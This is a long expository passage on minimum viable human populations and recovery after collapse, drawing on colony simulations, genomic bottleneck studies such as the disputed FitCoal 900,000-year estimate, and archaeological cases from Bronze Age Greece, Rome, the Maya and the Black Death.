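*An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (Arguello, Hammer and colleagues, 2023) gives a much lower figure, concluding that 22 people could maintain a Mars colony. However, its model covers only 28 years, about one human generation, and does not include genetics. Earth sends food every 78 weeks, and four new settlers may arrive with it. The colony counts as stable if it has at least ten people, or returns to ten within a year and a half of falling below that. The threshold is also unreliable because it rests on only five runs, in which colonies that began with 22, 30 or 34 people succeeded but those that began with 26 or 38 failed. Because the simulated colony receives supplies from Earth, the result has little bearing on whether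 a group could survive alone.

Being self-sufficient also means replacing whatever wears out. Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, requires a self-sustaining population to raise healthy new generations and to renew its equipment and stocks without essential imports. His example is a settlement of 1,000 people with 30 tonnes of equipment each. About 5% wears out every year, so the settlement must produce about 1,500 tonnes a year to maintain the full 30,000. If it starts with 3,000 tonnes and makes 3,000 a year, it reaches 30,000 in about 13 years. If it makes only 1,000 a year, its stock levels off at about 19,900 tonnes. Stored goods can cover a production shortfall only temporarily, and the same is true of a grace period after a catastrophe on Earth.

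Turyshev also shows how a brief drop in births can cause another a generation later. In a population of 1,000 spread evenly over ages 0 to 74, a 25% drop in births lasting five years reduces the total by only 1.7%. But twenty years later, 25% fewer people reach adulthood each year, and births fall again. He notes that published estimates are based on different family trees, mating rules and population histories, and concludes that "no universal founding number follows".

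### What changes for survivors on Earth

Marin and Beluffi's simulation starts with a crew of 98 people, 49 women and 49 men, all unrelated and about 20 years old. Survivors of a catastrophe would be of all ages, and many would be related. In Turyshev's population, which is spread evenly across ages, women in their twenties and thirties make up about 13% of the total, so a random group would need about 370 people to include 49 such women.

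The simulated crew also keeps modern life expectancy. Leaving aside accidents and the disaster, fewer than one person in 1,000 dies before the age of 32. Without modern medicine, many more would. If half of all children died before adulthood, the crew's rule of three children per fertile woman would leave only 1.35 surviving children per woman, and the crew would die out. Survivors with that death rate would need at least four children per woman and could not wait until 32 to start. They would also be unlikely to have the reliable contraception, family records and lasting obedience that yearly breeding rules require. Their disaster comes at the start, when a small group is most vulnerable.

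Other assumptions are too harsh for Earth. Marin also simulated 150 people without birth control, who could have children from age 18 and had three on average. The population grew almost exponentially, even though a disaster killed 30% of it in year 75. He counted this as a failure because the people overfilled the ship within two generations. On empty farmland, the same growth would begin a recovery. Survivors could also find partners in other groups, and would probably accept marriages between cousins rather than have no children. A few hundred people of mixed ages could therefore plausibly last if they had good land and more births than deaths.

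Survivors on Earth would also have easier work than settlers in space. Turyshev points out that Earth would still have its air pressure, gravity and accessible water after a disaster. Survivors would not have to make oxygen, space suits or airtight buildings, but farming and childcare would take as much time as ever, and perhaps more without machines.

They would also have salvage. If 1% of people survived and all equipment remained intact, each survivor would have 100 times as much as before. At Turyshev's rate of wear, and with no population growth, that would fall to the original amount per person in about 90 years. The real advantage would be smaller and shorter, because his rate assumes regular maintenance, and survivors could not maintain that many machines or find fuel and spare parts for most of them.

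## What human DNA shows about past population lows

Programmers choose the birth and death rates in simulated settlements. Real human groups have also been very small at times, and their descendants' DNA contains evidence of how small. Some of these groups crossed oceans or entered empty continents, so they are among the closest parallels to survivors starting again.

### How genomes record population size

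Everyone has two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. At any point along the chromosome, both copies descend from a single copy in a common ancestor, who may have lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. Traced back in time, two lines of descent tend to meet much sooner in a small population than in a large one. Geneticists call this meeting a coalescence, and they estimate past population size from how often coalescences happened in each period.

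PSMC, a very widely used program, needs only one person's genome. Peede, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Not Just Ne Ne-More*, explain how it works:

1. It compares the person's two copies letter by letter. Each difference is a mutation that arose after the common ancestor lived, so a stretch with many differences has an older common ancestor.
2. It works out where one stretch ends and the next begins. Neighboring stretches can have different common ancestors because parents shuffle their two copies of each chromosome when they make eggs and sperm. A single genome therefore contains a great many separate family trees.
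3. For each period of the past, it estimates the rate at which lines that were still separate met.
4. It inverts that rate to get the effective population size (Ne). Two lines have a 1/(2Ne) chance of meeting in any generation, so a rate of one in 20,000 means an Ne of 10,000.
5. It converts the results into years and individuals, using a mutation rate and a generation length that researchers have to supply.

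Two copies of a stretch of DNA whose common ancestor lived 20,000 generations ago differ at about one letter in 2,000, assuming a commonly used rate of 1.25 mutations per 100 million letters per generation. If the true rate were half that, all the estimated population sizes and dates would double.

Estimated effective population size (Ne) is an average over many generations, and small values dominate it. Suppose Ne is 10,000 for 99 generations and 100 for one. About as many ancestral lines meet in a common ancestor during that one generation as during the other 99 combined, and the average over all 100 generations is about 5,000. A geneticist would see a long, mild decline instead of a short, severe one. An ancient crash is therefore very hard to find in the DNA of living people if the population recovered within a generation or two.

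Ne is also not a headcount, and divisions within a population can inflate it. If a population splits into groups that rarely meet, lines in different groups can't coalesce, so the program reports a large population even if nobody was added. *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure* (Cousins, Scally and Durbin, 2025) cites a general mathematical result about this problem. For any history of a freely mixing population that grows and shrinks, there is a history of separate groups with constant sizes that produces exactly the same rates of coalescence. The anthropologist John Hawks prefers to read a low Ne as a sign of high inbreeding, which is closer to what the program measures.

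### The claimed near-extinction 900,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023) proposed the lowest population anyone has suggested for the whole human line in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*. They analyzed the genomes of 3,154 living people and concluded that our ancestors' population fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals roughly 930,000 years ago and stayed near that number for 117,000 years. Li Haipeng, a member of the team, told reporters that about 98.7% of human ancestors were lost at the start of the bottleneck (Taipei Times, 2023). The team suggested that a cooling climate caused the crash, and that warmer weather and the control of fire may have ended it.

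In 2010, *Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* had already estimated a drop in effective size about 980,000 years ago, from 100,000 to 10,000. Hu and colleagues estimated a far deeper crash, to 1,280. At the ratios of effective size to adults discussed earlier, 0.1 to 0.5, that would mean between about 2,600 and 12,800 adults.

If they are right, a population of a few thousand lasted for nearly 5,000 generations. A group that only just met Traill and colleagues' standard, a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations, would have had about a 29% chance of lasting that long. A population low of that length would also have removed about 85% of the genetic diversity present at its start.

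Hu's team used their own program, FitCoal. It counts how many chromosomes in the sample carry each variant, then tallies how many variants occur once, twice, three times and so on. Geneticists call this tally the site frequency spectrum. Unlike PSMC, FitCoal doesn't use the order of differences along the chromosome. A long period with a small population changes the balance between rare and common variants, and FitCoal searches for the population history whose expected tally best fits the real one.

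Other geneticists were doubtful from the start. Stephan Schiffels of the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology said that nobody could get such a precise number for a time so long ago. Li replied that the range was 1,270 to 1,300. Schiffels also pointed out that earlier methods had used the same data without finding a crash.

The fossil evidence is ambiguous. Hu and colleagues took a gap in the African and Eurasian fossil record as support for their result, but archaeologists have found remains from around that time in Kenya, Ethiopia, Europe and China. Chris Stringer, an expert on human evolution who reviewed the paper, told the Natural History Museum's James Ashworth that these sites could mean there was no bottleneck, or that it affected only part of the human population. Hu's team replied that the people in Eurasia may not have been our ancestors.

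Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, raised a more basic objection. Hu and colleagues found the bottleneck in African populations but saw no similar evidence in non-African ones. The ancestors of non-Africans separated from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, so both groups descend from the same population of 900,000 years ago, and a real crash at that date should appear in the DNA of both.

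Deng and colleagues then tested FitCoal on data from a population whose history they knew. They calculated the tally that Hu's crash would produce, then used a program called mushi to find a history that would give nearly the same tally without any sudden change in size. The resulting history had only a mild decline. They simulated genomes from it and gave them to two established programs, Relate and MSMC2, which both recovered roughly the right history. They gave FitCoal the exact tally expected from the same history, to rule out errors from random noise. FitCoal inferred a sharp, severe bottleneck that was not in that history.

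The tally leaves out most of the information in the genome, so very different histories can produce almost identical tallies, and a tiny change in the data can move the best fit from one history to another. Hu and colleagues did not report any measure of statistical uncertainty. Deng and colleagues say that doing so would probably have shown that many histories without a severe bottleneck fit about equally well.

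Two other tests failed to support the bottleneck. *Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that Hu's model fits the data worse than a model of the same kind with no bottleneck. *Accelerated Bayesian inference of population size history from recombining sequence data* reports that a newer program, phlash, had lower error than FitCoal on simulated data. Deng and colleagues list phlash among the failed attempts to replicate the bottleneck. In *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?* (Taub, 2024), the geneticist Aylwyn Scally says that if only one method detects a signal, its developers need to explain why the others miss it.

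Hu's group replied in July 2026 with *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues), which compared FitCoal and mushi against a benchmark of ten billion simulations. According to a Chinese Academy of Sciences summary, *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal's calculated tally matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and came very close in the rest, while mushi's was off by about two orders of magnitude. When the team simulated genomes from a population that had gone through the severe bottleneck, FitCoal detected the bottleneck but mushi did not. The team also reported no significant difference between the bottlenecks they inferred for Africans and non-Africans. If that finding holds up, it answers the objection about shared ancestry.

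The reply makes a good case that FitCoal calculates accurately, but it is less convincing on Deng and colleagues' complaint that FitCoal reports crashes in populations that never had one. A method that detects every real crash may also report false ones. Mushi's failure to find a sharp crash is also no surprise, because Deng and colleagues had set it to avoid sudden changes. Mushi's errors would undermine their test only if they made the tally that FitCoal received inaccurate. For now the critics have the stronger case, and the figure of 1,280 is not sound evidence that so few people can survive for 100,000 years.

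There may still have been a real low, at another time and in only part of the population. Cousins, Scally and Durbin analysed genomes from 26 present-day populations using a program they built to allow for separate ancestral groups. In the best-fitting model, two groups split about 1.5 million years ago and merged again about 300,000 years ago, contributing roughly 80% and 20% of the ancestry of everyone alive. The group that contributed 80% went through a strong bottleneck just after the split, and no model without this bottleneck fitted comparably well. But the other group had an effective size of about 39,000, so in this model our ancestors as a whole never fell to a few thousand.

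Hawks notes that several other studies, using different methods, have found a similar split and merger. But estimates for periods this old are uncertain. *Dating genomic variants and shared ancestry in population-scale sequencing data* also reports an apparent bottleneck 60,000 to 80,000 generations ago in every individual examined, but describes it as a likely artifact of less accurate dating in the distant past.

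### Founders who left many descendants

The evidence is much firmer for the last 100,000 years. The largest founder event in that time was the migration of modern humans out of Africa. *Indigenous Arabs are descendants of the earliest split from ancient Eurasian populations* reports that effective population size in non-African genomes was low between about 100,000 and 30,000 years ago and lowest around 60,000 years ago. *Khoisan hunter-gatherers have been the largest population* reports that effective population size fell to 9% of its earlier peak for the ancestors of Europeans, 8% for those of Asians, 31% for the Yoruba of West Africa, and 74% for the Khoisan of southern Africa.

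The number of people this represents is less certain. *Inferring the Joint Demographic History of Multiple Populations* put the effective size of the group that left Africa at about 2,100, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,400 to 2,900. The ancestors of its Chinese sample later went through a second reduction, to about 510 (310 to 910). The estimated dates were much less precise than the estimated sizes. *Robust Demographic Inference from Genomic and SNP Data* describes the European bottleneck with a single number that combines its length and depth. That number is often enough to determine the loss of diversity, since a population of 1,000 loses about as much over 100 generations as a population of 500 loses over 50.

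Most people now alive descend mainly from these migrants. *Resolving out of Africa event for Papua New Guinean population* found no substantial trace of an earlier migration even in Papuans, whom some researchers had thought might carry one. A founding population in the low thousands can therefore have billions of descendants. But the migrants kept the skills they needed to live as hunter-gatherers, and they had tens of thousands of years to multiply.

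The first Americans were fewer, with an effective size that the geneticist Jody Hey estimated in 2005 at under 80, about 1% of that of the Asian population they came from. If effective size is 23% to 50% of the number of adults, an effective size of 70 means about 140 to 300 adults. Hey had data from only nine places in the genome. A 2018 study by Nelson Fagundes and colleagues used more data and raised the estimated effective size to roughly 250. Both estimates are well below the long-term genetic goal of 500 but above the short-term goal of 50. The founders' descendants spread across two continents, which fits the earlier calculation that a small group loses little diversity if it grows fast.

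New Zealand is a better parallel for survivors who know how to farm. Polynesians settled it around 1300, bringing crops and dogs. In 1998 Rosalind Murray-McIntosh and colleagues studied mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit only from their mothers. They simulated settlements with different numbers of founding women and found that about 70, with a range of 50 to 100, best reproduced the variety among living Māori. A later study with more samples suggested 170 to 230, so the estimates differ by a factor of about three even for an event only 700 years old.

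If equal numbers of men and women came, New Zealand's first settlers numbered about 140 to 400. Historians usually put the Māori population at about 100,000 when James Cook arrived in 1769. Reaching that number would have required growth of 1.2% to 1.4% a year for more than four and a half centuries, without metal tools or modern medicine. It helped that the settlers arrived in several canoes, may have received newcomers for a while, and found large flightless birds that people had never hunted.

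### The health costs

Ashkenazi Jews show the harm that a founder event usually does. They number about 10 million today, and they have dozens of recessive disease variants that are rare in other populations. A recessive variant causes illness only in people who inherit it from both parents. About one Ashkenazi Jew in 30 is a carrier for Tay-Sachs disease, which destroys the nervous system and usually kills in early childhood. If carriers marry at random, both parents are carriers in one couple in 900, and a quarter of those couples' children have the disease, which makes the rate one birth in 3,600. In most populations, about one person in 300 is a carrier, and the rate is closer to one birth in 360,000.

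These variants became common because a few of the founders happened to carry them. To estimate how many founders there were, geneticists look for long stretches of DNA that unrelated people share. Shuffling breaks these stretches into shorter pieces each generation, so a long one points to a recent common ancestor. Using this method, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the Ashkenazi population had shrunk to an effective size of about 350 in the late Middle Ages.

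*Genome-wide data from medieval German Jews* (Waldman, Backenroth and colleagues, 2022) reports a much larger effective size of 1,563, with a 95% confidence interval of 1,364 to 1,751. This estimate came from 637 modern genomes, although the paper is best known for its ancient DNA. The two results imply a similar loss of genetic diversity, because the newer model keeps the population small for 20 generations. An effective size of 1,563 for that long removes about 0.6% of genetic diversity, as does an effective size of 350 for four or five generations. Geneticists can measure the total loss well, but have trouble telling a short, deep low from a long, shallow one. The narrow confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within the chosen model.

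The ancient DNA came from 33 people buried in the Jewish cemetery of Erfurt, Germany, in the 14th century. Eight of them carried disease variants known in Ashkenazi Jews today, so the founder event had already happened. The variants have stayed common for more than 600 years while the population grew enormously. Screening couples before they have children has succeeded in preventing these diseases, but survivors of a collapse would have no genetic tests.

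The Micronesian atoll of Pingelap is a closer parallel to a sudden catastrophe. A typhoon in about 1775 and the famine that followed left roughly 20 people alive there. One survivor carried a genetic variant for achromatopsia, which causes complete color blindness, poor eyesight and painful sensitivity to light. Between 4% and 10% of Pingelap's people now have the condition, compared with about one person in 30,000 worldwide. The population recovered nonetheless. Its survivors still had their language, their fishing skills and their land, and could eventually marry people from other islands.

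### Rapa Nui and the collapse that may not have happened

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, is the usual example of a small society that ruined itself. In the well-known version, the islanders cut down their forests and fell into war and famine in the 1600s, and their population dropped from perhaps 15,000 to about 3,000 before any European arrived.

In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues sequenced the genomes of 15 Rapa Nui (Easter Island) islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. People who lived soon after a population crash should have unusually long identical stretches in their two copies of each chromosome, because their parents would have been more closely related. The team estimated effective population size from the genomes, simulated the genetic effects of different population histories, and rejected a severe bottleneck in the 1600s. Their results fit a small population that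 kept growing until the 1860s. A milder decline is harder to exclude, and the genomes can't show whether the islanders were hungry or at war.

Outsiders caused the one certain population crash on Rapa Nui (Easter Island). In the 1860s Peruvian slave raiders carried off a large part of the population, including many who knew the island's traditions, and the few who returned brought smallpox. By 1877 only about 110 people remained. Their descendants number in the thousands, but the population recovered with outside contact and supplies, and nobody can now read the island's script, rongorongo.

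### A bottleneck with known dates

For human founders, geneticists have to infer the date, depth and effects of the population low from the same DNA. The northern elephant seal is easier to study because people recorded its near-extinction. Hunters killed the seals for their oil during the 19th century, until perhaps a few dozen were left on one Mexican island. More than 200,000 are alive today.

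*Genomic and fitness consequences of a near-extinction event* compared three possible histories with DNA from 96 seals. A bottleneck of six generations fit best, which matches the period of intensive hunting. The estimated effective size during those generations was six, with a confidence interval of 5 to 7.5. This is well below the number of seals alive at the time, partly because one dominant male fathers many of a colony's pups. Six generations at that effective size leave about 59% of the original diversity, by the formula used for human survivors.

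The estimated effective size before the hunting was 12,856, with a confidence interval of 2,828 to 20,275. The upper limit is about seven times the lower one, even though the population lived only two centuries ago and recorded history helped guide the model. By comparison, Li's range of 1,270 to 1,300 for a population 900,000 years ago looks implausibly narrow.

The seals seem surprisingly healthy. The same study found no link between inbreeding and body mass, blubber thickness, parasites or disease. It suggests that the bottleneck removed many of the most harmful variants. In its simulations, though, harmful variants strongly affected how the population fared after the hunting. Another 2024 study, by Rus Hoelzel and colleagues, used 260 modern genomes and eight from before or during the hunting, and did find damage, including lower breeding success in both sexes and less successful feeding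 trips by females.

Both can be right, because they measured different things. The effects of inbreeding are also hard to detect by comparing members of a population in which nearly all are inbred. The seals show that a mammal species can multiply several thousandfold after falling far below the short-term genetic goal of 50. But they had plenty of fish and squid, had legal protection from the early 20th century, and did not need to cooperate or remember a craft, as human survivors would.

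### Groups that left no descendants

All these cases are biased toward survivors, because geneticists can find a founder event in living people's DNA only if the founders have living descendants. Suppose 200 groups of 50 people each set out for new islands, and 180 of the groups die out. Centuries later, a geneticist who samples the inhabited islands finds 20 populations that each began with 50 people. The result would be the same if only 22 groups had set out and 20 had survived, so geneticists can't tell from the DNA whether a group of 50 has a 10% or a 90% chance of survival.

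Survivorship bias is total for humanity as a whole, because nobody would be here to sequence a genome if our ancestors had died out 900,000 years ago. If we could prove that they once numbered 1,280, we would know that a population that small can survive, but almost nothing about how likely it was to survive.

To estimate the odds of recovery, researchers also need to count the populations that failed, relying mostly on archaeology and written records. When Europeans reached Pitcairn and Henderson, two remote islands in the South Pacific, they found the remains of Polynesian settlements but no people. The settlers had depended on voyages from Mangareva, a larger island to the west, for goods and probably for marriage partners. They disappeared some time after those voyages stopped. Nobody knows how many died there and how many sailed away.

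Rising seas cut Flinders Island off from the Australian mainland and from Tasmania around 10,000 years ago. Its people, who probably numbered a few hundred at most, survived for several thousand years and then disappeared. Tasmania, with several thousand people, was still inhabited when Europeans arrived. Flinders is the more worrying case for long-term survival because its people clearly knew how to live there and lasted well over 100 generations. A drought, a series of accidents or a slow fall in births could have wiped them out.

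The Sadlermiut, an Arctic people of about 60 on Southampton Island in Hudson Bay, died out much faster. In the winter of 1902–03, a disease brought by a whaling ship killed all but a woman and a few children. A larger or more scattered people might have lost the same share and still had enough adults to survive.

Ancient DNA can fill in some of the missing cases, because it also comes from people and animals whose lines died out. In 2014, Maanasa Raghavan and colleagues used it to study the Paleo-Inuit, who lived across the North American Arctic for about 4,000 years before disappearing about 700 years ago. They were genetically distinct from the Inuit who replaced them and left little or no trace in living people. Their low genetic diversity suggests their population was always small.

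Low genetic diversity does not always lead to extinction, or at least not soon. Chan, Anderson and Hadly (2006), in *Bayesian Estimation of the Timing and Severity of a Population Bottleneck*, used remains from two Patagonian caves to trace the population of a burrowing rodent over 10,000 years. Its effective number of females fell from about 95,000 to fewer than 300 nearly 3,000 years ago, and the species is still alive, though endangered. Hawks notes that the ancestors of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, two human groups that lived in Eurasia, were highly inbred over a long period in which the African ancestors of modern humans were not. Both groups survived in that state for hundreds of thousands of years before they disappeared, and some living people inherited a few percent of their DNA from them.

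## Collapses in the archaeological and historical record

DNA can show that a people survived a disaster, but ruins and written records can also show whether they kept their towns, trade or writing. These records cover large societies that broke down, and they let researchers follow the survivors for centuries. None of these cases meets the definition of collapse given earlier, because no past society had industrial food, water and power to lose, and no past collapse happened nearly everywhere at once. Recovery also means something more modest here, such as regaining the earlier population, towns or writing.

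### What archaeologists mean by collapse

In the best-known definition, from anthropologist Joseph Tainter's *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), a society collapses when it rapidly loses much of an established level of social and political complexity, such as its layers of government and specialized occupations. The loss is relative to where the society started. *Fall of Rome in Collapse Theory* explains that a tribal organization would be very complex for a band of hunter-gatherers but simple for people who used to live under a chief.

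Tainter defines collapse as a rapid, substantial loss of social and political complexity, which can happen without deaths. He argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, armies and public works, and that each addition tends to cost more and achieve less. Eventually, giving up some of that complexity may leave many people better off.

In *Understanding Collapse* (2017), the British archaeologist Guy Middleton objects that writers use the word "collapse" too loosely. States and cities end, but the people, their languages and their farming usually continue, so he thinks writers should say exactly what collapsed. "The Maya collapse" suggests that the Maya vanished, though millions of people speak Mayan languages today. Middleton is also wary of stories about societies that destroyed themselves, such as Rapa Nui.

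In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) distinguishes between the failure of a government, an economy and a population, and uses the term "societal collapse" only when all three fail together, fairly quickly and for a long time. The distinction matters for recovery because a society can lose one and keep the others.

### Estimating population from radiocarbon dates

Prehistoric societies left no census records, so archaeologists often estimate their populations from radiocarbon dates. Living things take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon. After they die, they stop taking it in and what they contain decays at a known rate, so the amount left in a charred seed or a bone gives its approximate age. More people light more fires and throw away more bones, so a period with many dated remains probably had more people than one with few.

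Each radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, some more likely than others. Archaeologists add up these ranges for all the sites in a region into a curve called a summed probability distribution. The curve shows relative change in population, not the number of people. To find real declines, archaeologists repeatedly simulate dates from a steadily growing population and look for periods when the observed curve drops below the simulated range.

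The method assumes that archaeologists have dated a fair sample of what people left behind. Fernández-López de Pablo, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues (2019), in *Palaeodemographic modelling supports a population bottleneck during the Pleistocene-Holocene transition in Iberia*, used 907 dates to trace the hunter-gatherer population of Spain and Portugal. They found that it began to decline about 12,900 years ago, at the start of a cold period, and then stagnated until about 10,200 years ago. But they had to correct for the loss of older remains, which have had longer to decay. Intensive research on shell heaps had also produced a spike in dates along the Atlantic and northern coasts, while the interior had too few dates for a meaningful test.

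Evidence that a decline was real doesn't show what caused it. In *Bucking the trend*, Plunkett and Swindles (2022) warn that researchers tend to link climate and social change just because the two seem to coincide. They studied a remote upland site in the north of Ireland where people stayed through the climate swings of the last thousand years.

### The eastern Mediterranean after 1200 BCE

In the 13th century BCE, a network of trading states across the eastern Mediterranean and the Near East included Egypt, Assyria, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, and the Mycenaean kingdoms of Greece. The network collapsed in less than a century. Kemp (2024), in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*, gives 1177 BCE as a rough date, though the process took decades. The Hittite Empire disappeared, and fires destroyed the Syrian port of Ugarit and the palace at Pylos in Greece. Archaeologists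 still disagree about how much drought, earthquakes, raiders and revolts contributed.

Greece lost its palaces, most of its long-distance trade and probably a large part of its population. It also lost writing. Palace officials had kept accounts on clay tablets in Linear B, a script with about 90 signs for syllables and others for goods. Differences in handwriting suggest that a few dozen people wrote all the tablets found at Pylos. Archaeologists have found no letters, laws or stories in the script. Once the palaces were gone, there was no reason to train new scribes to keep their accounts, so the script soon died out. Nobody could read it until Michael Ventris deciphered it in 1952.

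Ordinary skills lasted much better. People still spoke Greek, grew grain and olives, wove cloth and worshipped some of the gods named on the tablets. One major technology, ironworking, even spread during the same centuries.

Greece was without writing for about 400 years. By the 8th century BCE its population and trade were growing again, and the Greeks had adapted an alphabet from the Phoenicians, whose trading cities on the coast of what is now Lebanon had kept their ships and their writing. Cyprus had also kept a script related to Linear B. Because the Greeks borrowed their alphabet, the 400-year gap is poor evidence of how long they would have needed to invent writing again.

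### The western Roman Empire

In the 5th century CE the western Roman Empire broke up into kingdoms under Germanic rulers. The effects differed greatly from place to place. Kemp describes a woman born in Roman Britain in 360 who could have grown up in a prosperous market town with coins and soldiers. By sixty she would have lived in a country with no large towns, no currency and no Roman officials. An aristocrat in southern France, by contrast, might have noticed little change except in who collected the taxes.

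Historians disagree about how bad the fall was. David Porreca's review in *Resource Depletion, Despotism and the End of Empires* presents the historian Bryan Ward-Perkins as a critic of those who see continuity and gradual change in this period. Ward-Perkins uses pottery as evidence because it survives in the ground when most other goods do not. Roman potters made good, standardized pots in enormous quantities, and traders carried them hundreds of miles, to poor households as well as rich ones. Western Europe may not have had pottery this good, plentiful and widely traded again until the 14th century, some 800 years later. In much of Britain, potters stopped using the wheel for two centuries or more.

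Greenland's ice provides independent evidence, because smelting releases lead that the wind carries north. *When Rome fell civilization did decline* (2013) uses lead levels in the ice to support Ward-Perkins's argument that material life declined sharply. Later measurements show a large drop in lead as early as the 2nd century, during a major epidemic, so some of the decline came long before the last western emperor lost power in 476.

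In ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), the historian Bret Devereaux found a lot of continuity in language, religion and literature, and a more mixed picture for political institutions and cities. Both sides have good evidence because they study different things. A few thousand priests, monks and officials could keep Latin, scripture and law alive. Cheap, well-made pots needed large workshops, safe roads and many customers, and knowing how to make them helped little once these were gone.

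The city of Rome shrank from about a million people to 30,000, and no other city in western Europe reached a million until London did around 1800. Western Europe's total population recovered much sooner, by about the 11th or 12th century. The Church preserved part of Roman learning in the West. The eastern half of the empire survived another thousand years, and scholars in the Islamic world translated and extended Greek science. In the 12th century, western Europeans relearned much of Ptolemy's astronomy from Arabic translations.

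### The Classic Maya lowlands

The Maya of what is now northern Guatemala, Belize and southern Mexico lived in dozens of rival kingdoms. In 2018 Marcello Canuto and colleagues used an airborne laser survey to estimate that 7 to 11 million people lived in the central lowlands between 650 and 800 CE. Over the next two centuries, kings stopped putting up dated monuments, and most people in many of the southern cities left or died. The last known monument with a date in the full Maya calendar is from 909. Droughts, wars and exhausted soils probably all contributed, but researchers still debate how much each mattered.

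Writing survived this time because northern cities such as Chichén Itzá were growing while the southern ones emptied. Maya scribes were still making books when the Spanish arrived in the 16th century, about 600 years after the collapse. After the conquest, Spanish priests burned most of the books, and within a few generations nobody could read the script.

The southern interior of the Maya lowlands never regained its former population, and much of it was still thinly settled forest in the 20th century. Knowledge of farming survived, as some Maya stayed in the interior and others went on growing the same maize in the north and the highlands. But trade had shifted to coastal routes, and few people had a reason to move back. Survivors may therefore keep their skills and still not rebuild in the same place.

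Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people on the Mississippi, is a smaller example. According to Kemp, it lost half its population within fifty years and was empty a little over a century later. Nobody rebuilt it, and Native peoples avoided a large area to its southeast, but much of its culture survived in other communities.

### The Black Death

Between 1347 and 1351, plague killed at least a third of Europe's people, and perhaps half or more. In *British Economic Growth* (2015), Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that England had 4.8 million people in 1348 and 2.6 million in 1351. New outbreaks kept the population from recovering, and by 1450 it had fallen to about 1.9 million. It did not pass its 1348 level until the 17th century.

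Governments mostly kept working. In 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold wages at pre-plague levels, and courts tried to enforce it. England and France were soon fighting major battles again. The closest to an exception was Norway, where the plague killed much of the small elite, and the kingdom came under joint rule with Denmark over the next half century.

The plague left fields, plows and mills undamaged, so each survivor had about twice as many of them. English laborers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century. Knowledge kept growing even though society had lost a large share of its people. Around 1450, when Europe's population was near its lowest, Johannes Gutenberg began printing books with movable type in Germany.

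Skills also survived, because many people in different places had them. Suppose a town had ten blacksmiths, each with a 50% chance of dying. The chance that all ten died would be about one in 1,000. If each had a 99% chance of dying, it would be about 90%. The Black Death is therefore good evidence that farming societies can withstand losing half their people if their equipment survives, but weak evidence about a catastrophe that kills 99%.

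### Downturns across 16 regions

Famous cases may not be typical, so some researchers have compared larger numbers of declines. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed radiocarbon dates from 16 regions on six continents, covering 30,000 years. It found 154 downturns, which were periods when the frequency of dates in a region fell below the range expected from steady growth.

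The median downturn lasted 98 years. About 30% lasted 50 years or less, and 29 of the 154 lasted more than 500. Only a third involved a drop of more than 50%. In this study, a downturn ends when the curve rejoins the expected range, even if the population has not returned to its old level. In 86% of cases, the curve was still below its starting point when the downturn ended.

Riris and colleagues score recovery with the formula 2L/(L + G) − 1, where L is the drop from the starting level to the lowest point and G is the gap that remains at the end. A score of 0 means the population stayed at its lowest point, and 1 means it returned to its starting level. The median score was 0.64, so a typical region had regained about 78% of its losses by the end of a downturn.

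Riris and colleagues' main finding is that populations with more frequent downturns lost less in each one and recovered more fully afterwards. Frequency accounted for 46% of the variation in how well populations withstood downturns and 29% of the variation in recovery. Farmers and herders had more frequent downturns than other groups. The researchers suggest that people learned about their land through repeated setbacks and strengthened the networks they used to share knowledge, but they call this speculation.

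The study's measure of frequency weakens this finding. The study numbers the downturns in each region in order, then divides each downturn's number by its length in years. A region's fifth downturn therefore scores 100 per thousand years if it lasted 50 years, but only 10 if it lasted 500. This makes short downturns count as frequent, and they may be shallower because the population had less time to fall. Some of the link between frequency and resilience could come from this calculation rather than from anything people learned.

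Riris and colleagues left out studies that reported no downturns, so their sample excludes the most stable populations. Radiocarbon dates also can't distinguish the survivors' descendants from newcomers who moved onto empty land, and only the survivors' recovery is relevant to a worldwide catastrophe. The durations are more useful than the claim about resilience, because they suggest that regional declines often took several generations to end even though other regions could send people and goods.

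### How states age

Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) describes how Marten Scheffer and colleagues analyzed the lifespans of 324 premodern states, using methods from medical research on human lifespans. A state's risk of ending in a given year rose steeply for about its first 200 years and then leveled off. An earlier study of 42 empires had found that this risk did not change with age.

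Scheffer's team found a similar pattern in 291 political units from a second database, Seshat. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) also describes the team's evidence that some societies recovered more slowly as they aged. Pueblo maize farmers in what is now the southwestern United States went through crises around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285, and each recovery was slower than the last. Riris and colleagues found instead that repeated downturns made populations more resilient. Both findings could be true, since one set of institutions might weaken while people's knowledge of farming and the land improved.

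The end of a state is often much less serious than a collapse. Kemp, who compiled the main dataset, counts coups, changes of dynasty and Rome's change from republic to empire as the end of a state. He plans to separate true collapses from changes of ruler, but the dataset does not yet do this. The dataset also leaves out the Maya because their states or dates were too uncertain.

The dataset also includes only states that controlled more than one city and had institutions that didn't depend on one leader's personal appeal, so it would leave out a warlord who held a valley for three years. Young states therefore look safer than they would if the data included every failed attempt to found one. This matters after a catastrophe, when people would be trying to form new governments and many attempts might fail early.

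### Who gained and who lost

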